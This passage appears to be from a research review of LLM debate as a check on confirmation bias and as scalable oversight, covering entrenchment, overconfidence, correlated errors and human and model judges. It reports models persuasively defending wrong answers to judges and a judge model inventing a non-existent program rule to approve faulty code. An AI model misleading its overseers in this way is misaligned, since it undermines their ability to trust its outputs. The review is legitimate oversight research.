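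To guarantee real opposition in a further test, Qian privately told one debater in a pair to argue against the other's central conclusion. The share of replies in which the other debater leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but it changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. The opposition did weaken Qwen's support for its earlier reasons, though Qwen kept its conclusion. On a scale from 1 to 7, its support for its earlier statement averaged 5.54 after the opposing argument and 6.76 after meaningless filler.

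A model seems less likely to change an answer once it has stated it. Qwen gave its eventual choice a probability of 45.9% when it had read only the question, and 93.0% once its own answer was in the prompt. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Part of the rise may be justified, because the models reasoned before choosing an answer, but the first probability was measured without any reasoning.

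We can't attribute the contrast with *The Cost of Consensus* to the debate rules alone. Qian's debaters were larger reasoning models, faced one opponent's message at a time and answered questions of opinion, while Ministral faced nine peers on hard arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, also kept most of its answers, despite debating under the same rules as the models that yielded.

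### Confident advocates and a separate judge

Debating models may stick to their positions because they think they are winning. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models. Each debater privately estimated its chance of winning after each of its three speeches. Average confidence rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% after the last. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should add up to about 100%, but the sum of their closing estimates averaged 167%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance.

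Differences in ability can't explain the debaters' rising confidence, because confidence also rose from 64.1% to 75.2% when models debated copies of themselves. When Prasad and Nguyen told the debaters that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence started at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%.

The timing of the estimates may have contributed. Each debater gave its estimate after writing its latest speech but before reading its opponent's, so it had always seen one more speech from its own side. A careful debater would have allowed for the speech it hadn't seen. Asking the models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise to about 3 points, which suggests that they had been neglecting the other side's case.

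An advocate's overconfidence matters less when a separate judge decides. These estimates reflect how strongly a debater expects to win the argument, which is different from believing the assigned answer. A court can reach a fair verdict when both lawyers expect to win, provided the judge weighs what they present and ignores how sure they are.

Overconfidence does more harm when the debater's own opinion affects the outcome, as in peer debate, where the debaters vote. In the looser procedures that Liang et al. and Fan et al. tested, the opponent can accept the first answer, but one that is overconfident about winning may be slow to do so.

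A judge could also mistake confidence for evidence. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna recorded how confident the debaters said they were. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's average stated confidence after debate was 95.1%, and correct copies were only 1.4 points more confident than incorrect ones. The difference was 4.2 points after self-correction, so stated confidence was an even poorer guide to accuracy after debate.

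Prasad and Nguyen could not test whether the more confident side argued better, because their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

### Debates that strengthen the first preference

*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which players take turns removing objects. The game it analyses most closely is Fibonacci Nim, where a player may take up to twice as many objects as the opponent has just taken. The best move can be calculated, so the researchers could tell whether a model's preferred move was right. They sampled 20 moves from a model at each position, then had copies of it debate for three rounds. Moves that the model initially chose more than half the time gained support during the debate, whether they were right or wrong.

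Oh and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two debaters. If both propose the same move, it stands. If only one proposes it, it wins with a probability equal to its popularity before the debate, p₀. The probability of the move after the next round is then

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ² + 2pₜ(1 − pₜ) × p₀

If a debater starts with a 0.60 probability of proposing a move, that probability rises to 0.65, 0.69 and 0.74 over three rounds. A starting probability of 0.40 falls to 0.26, so if the move is right, the debate makes it less likely to win, regardless of how good the reasons for it are.

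Oh and colleagues describe an echo chamber in which popularity beats logic, but a vote over nine independent answers would strengthen the favoured answer by almost as much. Their result shows that debate failed to correct the language model's preference, but it doesn't show that debate did more harm than voting would have. In support of their own model, they report that its predictions differ from the data by an average of −2.5%. Individual errors could be larger, since positive and negative differences cancel out in the average.

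One remedy has each debater write out a strategy first and then work from its own version of the prompt. Its win rate was 19.0% higher than that of ordinary debate. Much of the improvement seems to come from better first answers, since the preparation raised GPT-4o-mini's share of best moves from 40% to 57% before any debate. On CommonsenseQA with GPT-4o, the full method did no better than self-consistency (83.9% against 84.8%).

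An assigned opponent doesn't necessarily stop a model's initial leaning from strengthening. In *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2024), two copies of a model argued for and against a political or social statement, and a third copy rated its agreement from −10 to 10 before and after reading the debate. Fair debates often strengthened the third copy's initial leaning, especially when that leaning was moderate, but some led a model with a strong view to reconsider.

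The researchers also ran debates in which the side the third copy favoured deliberately argued badly. In 9 of 14 combinations of model and language, these debates changed the third copy's views more on average than fair debates did. Its views could therefore change, but a competent defence usually limited how much.

If the listener favours its original side more strongly after a fair debate, this resembles the polarisation that Lord, Ross and Lepper found among people who read mixed evidence on the death penalty. It could also be a reasonable response to unequal arguments. Carro and colleagues found that models argue more persuasively for the side they already favour. Here the debaters and the listener were copies of one model, so the listener's side may have been argued better.

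Rennard and colleagues also gave 20 people debates on 16 of the statements. The people held on to their views about religion, race and the economy more firmly than the models did. They were easier to persuade on statements that few people have strong views about, such as that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles.

### Copies that share a mistake

A debate between copies of one model starts with little variety. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) points out that a slanted prompt also gives both sides the same starting slant.

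Even different models often make the same mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a comparison of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance.

Shared errors limit how accurate even a perfect judge can be. Suppose two debaters each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 9 questions, and a judge who always chose the right answer when either debater gave it would score 91%. If they were both wrong on 20, the judge would score only 80%. Suppose they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of those 20 questions. They would have nothing to dispute on those 12, and on the other 8 they would defend different wrong answers.

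On a yes-or-no question, assigning opposite sides guarantees that one debater defends the right answer, though a copy of the model may defend it badly if its own answer was the opposite. On an open question, a debater must first propose a rival answer. If that debater is another copy of the same model, the rival answer may also be wrong.

Giving copies of a model different roles makes their errors differ somewhat. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), copies played an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic while checking claims against evidence. The advocate's and the expert's errors had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean they always failed on the same cases. The correlation between the sceptic's and the advocate's errors was 0.52 overall, and about 0.3 to 0.4 on two of the sets of claims. Telling a copy to doubt can therefore change its judgements, but this did not always change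 the outcome, because the advocate and the expert could outvote the sceptic.

### Mixing different models

A different model may have learned facts that the first one didn't, and it can reach a rival answer on its own. The fact-checking study mentions a round-table discussion in which using models from several families gave the largest gain, while debate among copies of one model was not effective. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, mixed teams also overturned more of their wrong majorities, but a vote among the same mix of models did at least as well overall. Much of the benefit of variety therefore doesn't require a debate.

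Other results are less encouraging. The best mixed team in *SLMJury* scored 84.52%, while its strongest member scored 87.81% alone. The other two members were weaker, so persuasion could lower the team's accuracy more than in a team of equally strong models. Qian's mixed groups expressed more disagreement than single-model groups, but switched options about as rarely.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested two mixed teams of ten, each with five copies of two models:

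| Team and questions | Mixed debate | Mixed self-correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen and Llama, GSM-Hard | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen and Llama, MMLU-Hard | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama and Ministral, GSM-Hard | 62.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama and Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 48.0% | 54.5% |

They compare each team with its best member and conclude that mixing models usually hurts, but that comparison looks unreliable. Before any exchange, at least one member of the Qwen and Llama team had the right answer on only 19.3% of the GSM-Hard questions, compared with 39.7% for ten copies of Qwen and 45.3% for ten copies of Llama. Mixing the two models should not halve that figure, so the mixed team probably faced harder questions or different settings.

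Comparing the table's two columns is safer, because they differ only in whether the members read one another's answers. Debate scored lower in three rows and 12 points higher in the fourth. That gain, for Llama and Ministral, comes from a single run of 100 questions and needs repeating before anyone relies on it, especially as the same team did worse with debate on MMLU-Hard.

The most capable models may share too many errors to correct one another. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models share more errors if they come from the same developer, have the same base architecture or are both accurate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

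The forecasting figure exaggerates how much bias the models share. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both are off by 90 points, and their errors match on every other question too. Multiple-choice questions with fixed answers avoid this problem, and the 60% overlap there still leaves many cases in which two models are wrong in different ways. A second model is most useful as an opponent when it is about as accurate as the first but tends to fail on different questions. This combination becomes harder to find as models improve.

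## Does hearing both sides correct a judge who already has a view?

In a debate between opposing sides, any correction has to come from the judge, who may favour one answer before the debate and still favour it afterwards. To measure whether debate corrects such a judge, researchers have to record the judge's answer before and after the debate. Two recent experiments with people did this.

### Accuracy before and after a debate

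Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views on Covid-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Both groups judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The right answers came from scientific papers.

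Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate session, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds. In a consultancy session, one copy argued for an assigned answer. In both, judges could question the models before answering again. Across 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

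A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for claims about climate change, and reports an advantage for debate over consultancy of 4 to 10 points across Covid-19 and climate claims. The 10-point advantage was on Covid-19 claims, so the advantage on climate claims was probably smaller.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and artificial embryos. About half of them started with a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each person then chose between two specific statements. For supersonic aircraft, the choices were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into them and gave up.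 The second statement is false, but the false general belief makes it look more likely.

In the main debate condition, 92 people read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who talked to a consultant instead, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy would therefore have tended to rise even if the debate had only confused its members and made them guess again. But guessing would also have made them abandon about half of their right answers. They abandoned only 4 of 38 right answers and corrected 19 of 54 wrong ones, so they must have learned something from the arguments.

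Both experiments made the truth easier to defend than it might be elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters web pages to cite, and found plenty of factual sources but had to search for misleading ones. Carro and colleagues required the debater on the false side to stay consistent with the false general belief. In the supersonic debate, one side cited Concorde, which began passenger service in 1976, while the other had to argue that something that doesn't exist can't be banned.

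### What a win over consultancy shows

Consultancy is a weak standard for a test of bias, because the consultant is wrong half the time. Suppose a judge is right on 60% of questions at first, adopts the consultant's answer half the time, and otherwise keeps the first answer. The judge's final accuracy is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55

A judge who ignored the consultant would have stayed at 60%. Judges who are open to persuasion therefore do worse under consultancy, although a remedy for confirmation bias is supposed to make them more open. This means debate can outperform consultancy without making judges more willing to give up a mistake.

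Average accuracy in the Covid-19 study stayed flat because large shifts of this kind nearly cancelled out. The judges were easy to persuade. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant was wrong.

A better measure is what happened to each judge's first answer. The counts below follow from the percentages that the two studies report.

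| Study and method | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In both studies, debate corrected judges' wrong answers no more often than consultancy did. Its advantage was that judges kept more of their right answers, because an opponent protected them from a misleading adviser.

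A single adviser who was right corrected mistakes better than a debate did. In the Covid-19 study, a consultant who argued for the truth against a judge's wrong first answer persuaded the judge in 75% of cases. Similarly, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that talking with a model told to debunk an antisemitic conspiracy theory substantially reduced belief in it among 1,224 Americans who had endorsed it. But in the Covid-19 study, a consultant who argued for a wrong answer against a judge's right first answer also succeeded in 51% of cases. A judge who can't tell in advance whether an adviser is right therefore has reason to want to hear an opponent too.

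The judges' first answers also predicted their last ones better after a debate than after consultancy. In the Covid-19 study, 85% of judges who started right ended right after a debate, compared with 45% of those who started wrong, a gap of 40 points. After consultancy, the gap was 23 points. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the gap was 54 points after debate and 15 after consultancy. We'd expect this if opposing arguments partly cancel out and the judge falls back on a first impression. Some of each gap is there because people start out right on the easier questions, but that should apply to both methods.

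To isolate the effect of opposition on bias, an experiment would need a presenter who gives both sides fairly, as in the 1972 trial study by Thibaut, Walker and Lind. A group that reconsiders its answers without advice would also help. These two experiments had neither the presenter nor the group.

The comparison with consultancy has practical weaknesses as well. In the Covid-19 study, all 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised, and may have been better at weighing arguments. Carro and colleagues used different people for each method, but the debate group began ten points below the consultancy group. The groups were so small that the debate group's nine-point lead at the end could be due to chance.

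### Confident judges

Confirmation bias should be strongest in judges who are sure of their first answer. Rahman and colleagues divided the sessions by how confident the judge was before hearing any argument. They call a change from wrong to right beneficial and a change from right to wrong harmful.

| Confidence before | Beneficial changes, debate | Beneficial changes, consultancy | Harmful changes, debate | Harmful changes, consultancy |
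| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

Debate led to significantly fewer harmful changes than consultancy at every level of judge confidence. Consultancy corrected more mistakes than debate only among the most confident judges, but the differences in beneficial changes could all be due to chance.

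After a debate, the most confident judges corrected a third of their wrong answers, and the least confident corrected over 60%. Some of that resistance was reasonable, since the percentages imply that the most confident judges had been right about 70% of the time to begin with, compared with 57% for the least confident. But if they were resisting for good reasons, they should also have kept more of their right answers. They abandoned 13.1%, about the same as the 11.8% among the least confident. Their resistance to correction is the closest thing to confirmation bias in the results, and it remained after the debate. The comparison is rough because the low-confidence group had only about 60 debate sessions.

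Debate did make the judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure someone was and whether they were right:

B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the stated confidence as a fraction, o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and N is the number of answers. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

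The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Before hearing any arguments, they did slightly worse than a person who always says 50%. Debate made them slightly better than that, and consultancy made them much worse.

The change in confidence among judges who stayed wrong measures entrenchment more directly. Among those with mainstream views, confidence in a wrong answer rose by 20.0 points after consultancy and by 9.9 after debate. Adding an opponent halved the increase but did not eliminate it.

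Carro and colleagues found a similar contrast. Average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after debate and from 57 to 73 after consultancy, although accuracy did not improve after consultancy. Confidence after a debate also predicted accuracy fairly well. Across several of their debate conditions, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85, though only 27.6% of answers were that confident.

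### General beliefs and particular answers

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate helped judges with mainstream views most. These judges scored 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics scored 4.7 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. Both figures compare final scores, and the changes from before to after look quite different:

| Judges | Change with debate | Change with consultancy |
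| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | +6.9 points | −7.5 points |
| Sceptical | +7.0 points | +5.0 points |

Debate helped the two groups equally. The groups differed because consultancy misled mainstream judges far more than sceptics. When a wrong consultant opposed a right first answer, 60% of mainstream judges abandoned that answer, compared with 39% of sceptics. Perhaps people who already distrust official sources are also slower to believe a chatbot that cites those sources. This difference is uncertain, because a statistical model that allowed for repeated answers from the same person did not show a significant difference between the groups in debate's advantage over consultancy.

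The sceptics' general views also did little to lower the accuracy of their first answers, which was 62.0%, compared with 64.2% for the mainstream judges. Someone who thinks masks are useless can still accept that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones. The study therefore shows that debate improved sceptics' answers to particular questions, but it provides little evidence about whether debate can overcome scepticism.

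General beliefs mattered much more in the study by Carro and colleagues. Before the debate, people with a false general belief chose the right statement 20.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the others. After the debate, they chose it 44.4% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the others. The group with the false belief gained 24 points but was still wrong more often than right, and with 45 people in the group, the gain was not statistically significant on its own.

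That group also started with twice as many wrong answers, 36 compared with 18 among people with a true general belief. Debate corrected 13 of the 36 (36%) and 6 of the 18 (33%). In these small samples, people with a false general belief were more likely to give a wrong first answer, but debate corrected their wrong answers about as often.

But these beliefs were weakly held. Average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100, and Carro and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about. Giving a fact to someone who has never heard of Concorde is easier than changing the mind of someone who has defended a position for years.

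If a debate changed a general belief, the change should carry over to related questions. To test this, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one on the same subject. For instance, after the debate about the 1970s ban, they might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question they answered before the debate and 58.4% on the new question after it.

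The experiment leaves open whether the benefit transferred. Carro and colleagues suggest that it did, since 58.4% is close to the 57.6% scored by people who answered the question they had seen debated. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and given the margin of error, the true difference between the two scores could be as large as about 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other. The scores could therefore be similar by chance.

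### Attention to the other side

A judge can only be persuaded by arguments they take in. *Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eye movements of 40 people at a university as they read about eight disputed topics, such as whether humans should colonise space. For four topics, participants used a system in which GPT-4 played several characters with different professions, who discussed the topic in rounds. For the other four, they used a search tool that lists arguments for and against side by side.

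The system was looser than a debate between opposing sides. Some characters were neutral, users could replace the ones they didn't like, and nobody gave a verdict. The topics had no right answers, so Shi and colleagues measured attention and changes of opinion instead of accuracy.

Their measure of attention compares the average time spent on each character who disagreed with the reader (a) with the average time spent on each one who agreed (b):

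share of attention = a / (a + b)

Suppose a reader spends 30 seconds on two opposing characters and 60 seconds on three friendly ones. Then the average time per opposing character, a, is 15 seconds, and the average per friendly character, b, is 20 seconds. The opposing side's share is a / (a + b) = 15 / 35, or 0.43. A share above 0.5 would mean the reader spent more time per character on the opposing side.

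The debate system did not significantly raise this share compared with the search tool, nor did it shift readers further from their original opinions. The search tool was a demanding comparison because it already showed both sides. The result suggests that presenting the arguments as a conversation added little to a balanced list. It doesn't show how either would compare with an ordinary search, where people can easily avoid the other side.

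Debate did help people who scored high on a questionnaire about favouring confirming information. They generally paid less attention to opposing arguments, but this tendency was weaker when they used the debate system. But the more familiar readers were with a topic, the less effective the system was. In interviews, the more knowledgeable readers said they read selectively and lost interest in opposing characters when later rounds were poor.

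Eye movements are an indirect measure of open-mindedness. Shi and colleagues point out that the debates contained less text and were easier to read, so people would need to spend less time on them. Someone may also read an opposing argument closely just to find fault with it.

Style can sway even judges who read everything. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested 369 people and found that rhetorical style moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

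### Several judges

Using several judges might cancel out some individual biases. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 teams of three and worked out how each team would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of teams before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each person's vote by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% was the highest final score of any method they tried with people.

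Most of the extra improvement is probably arithmetic. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

The individual members of these teams improved by 13 points. If they went from 46% to 59%, the formula predicts that the majority would go from 44% to 63%, which is very close to what happened. Voting exaggerates any change that crosses 50% because it amplifies whichever way the members lean. Weighting by confidence then added 2.8 points to the final score, or two teams out of 72.

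When most members of a team shared a false general belief, the weighted vote was still right only 44.4% of the time after the debate.

Discussion among the judges didn't help either. In another condition, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then talked it over in small groups. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

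### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models. When the models weren't told what to believe, they usually answered correctly without debate, so it had less room to improve their accuracy. With debate, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of statistical significance (p = .068, where the usual limit is .05). Three other large models showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing.

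Carro and colleagues conclude that people benefit from debate and weaker models generally don't. Part of the contrast comes from where each started. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 17 of its 162 right answers, or 10%, almost the same rate as the human judges. It corrected 5 of its 28 wrong answers, or 18%, while people corrected 35%. Now suppose that people had started at 85% and changed their answers at the same rates as before:

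0.85 × (1 − 0.105) + 0.15 × 0.352 ≈ 0.81

They would have lost about four points, because they would have had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. GPT-5.2 started from the same level and improved, so the loss is not inevitable. The relative ability of the judge and the debaters may also have affected the result.

To study models that begin with a mistaken view, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold either a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then moved further towards whichever belief it had been given:

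| Instructed belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 91.4% | 93.4% | 92.0% | 75.0% |
| False | 13.1% | 8.1% | 11.0% | 21.0% |

The changes after debate are too small to be reliable by themselves. They were larger when the final question differed from the one debated, with a 7.6-point rise for the true belief and a 9.1-point fall for the false one. Hearing both sides seems to have strengthened the model's assigned view, much as mixed evidence on the death penalty strengthened people's existing views in a 1979 study. Hearing a single adviser weakened the assigned view, whether that view was true or false.

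Other models responded differently. When instructed to hold a false belief, GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Hearing both sides can therefore correct or entrench an instructed belief, depending on the model.

It is doubtful that the assigned views were beliefs. The models were instructed to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have found these instructions contradictory. A model that kept its assigned view may have been following the first instruction, without any bias in how it weighed the arguments.

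Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and Covid-19 beliefs of their human judges. Its accuracy was 78.5% after debates in which the debaters knew these details, compared with 69.8% when it had no assigned background. The assigned beliefs did not stop the model from reaching the right verdict, even though half of the people it imitated were sceptics. These are final scores, so they don't show how often the debate changed the model's verdict.

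## When does an opponent tell the judge something useful?

An opponent can help a judge only by supplying something that the judge lacks and can use. In the first experiments where debate clearly worked, the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. In later experiments, everyone had the same material, so the opponent had to be better than the judge at spotting mistakes.

### A text the judge cannot read

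*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Two people who had read the story defended different answers, one right and one wrong. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the 19 participants were undergraduates from New York University's debate team.

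The judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and the debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for the consultancies. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. An opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage: judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one.

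*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results from models on the same kind of question. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 arguments and a second model picked the most persuasive one.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

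Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This supports the premise that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one, at least when judges can rely on the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without checked quotations, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

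### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of 128 questions. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models of varying strength acted as judges. On three sets, only the debaters could read an article. On five others, which covered maths, logic, science and common misconceptions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone.

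| Judge | Article hidden from judge | Nothing hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = .037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no clear difference (p = .10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

The ninth set used images, and debate made no clear difference there either. Debate beat consultancy on the text questions, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time.

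Debate made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when it judged copies of itself and nothing was hidden. Debate worked better when an article was hidden from the judge, but every judge did better still when it read the article itself. Much of the benefit in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from finding evidence. Kenton and colleagues point out that judges in Khan and colleagues' tests did better with the quotations alone than with both the quotations and the arguments.

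Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Having the judge write a chain of thought before its verdict didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy. They suggest that weak judges then followed their own reasoning and disregarded the debaters' better arguments, but they did not test this.

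In another comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro defended the answer it thought was right, either alone or against an opponent. This setup is closer than the assigned debates to challenging a model's first answer. With an opponent, judges caught many more of Gemini's wrong choices but accepted fewer of its right ones. On the questions with nothing hidden, Gemini had chosen correctly 84% of the time, so judges had many more right choices to reject than wrong ones to catch. Adding an opponent left the strongest judge's overall accuracy about the same and lowered the weaker judges' accuracy.

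### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what distinguishes the cases where debate helps from those where it fails. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A copy of that model, the critic, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. This procedure is looser than opposing-side debate because the critic has no assigned side. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

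The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Programs can be checked against hidden tests, and puzzle answers against the known final grid.

Accuracy would flatter a judge that approves everything, so Elasky and colleagues used a score called macro-F1. For wrong solutions, precision P is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall R is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. These combine into

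F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for right solutions. If 74% of solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 74%, but its F1 is 0.85 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic, in hundredths, and how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

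| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | grids | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | grids | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
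| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two differences are not. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3, because the simpler prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairs, including the two where debate failed, so this advantage alone doesn't predict a gain. In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions.

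One programming problem illustrates both conditions. The task was to build a tree of n connected points so that the sizes of all its branches add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposed program rejected only totals below n. With three points, it would accept a total of 3, although the minimum is 5. Without a critic, the judge ran the sample cases from the problem and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge recalculated that minimum, tried a case that neither debater had run, and rejected the program.

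In another problem, the critic for gpt-oss found that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied that the program had a special rule for zero and approved it with 99% confidence. Reading the short program would have shown that it had no such rule.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough by itself. A Claude Opus model decided which verdicts counted as checked, with no human review, and one of the judges it assessed was also a Claude Opus model. Still, the fall from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss is too large for a few labelling errors to explain.

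Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed all the later speeches, 94% to 99% of verdicts in the three successful pairs stayed the same, and the procedure used about half as many tokens. With the two Qwen pairs, they also tried giving the judge a second independent proposer, which defended a solution too. This made no clear difference in one pair and lowered the score in the other. They did not compare the critic with a vote over several verdicts from the judge, so they did not test whether a critic works better than independent attempts that use the same compute.

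### How much an objection should count

How far an objection should change the judge's mind depends on how often the critic objects to wrong answers and how often it objects to right ones. Let r be the probability that an answer is right before the critic responds. The hit rate h is the chance that the critic objects to a wrong answer, and the false-alarm rate f is the chance that it objects to a right one. By Bayes' rule,

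P(right | objection) = f·r / (f·r + h·(1 − r))

P(right | agreement) = (1 − f)·r / ((1 − f)·r + (1 − h)·(1 − r))

The counts that Elasky and colleagues report give these rates for their critics on the programming problems. Suppose the judge starts out 70% sure that an answer is right:

| Critic | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance right after objection | Chance right after agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
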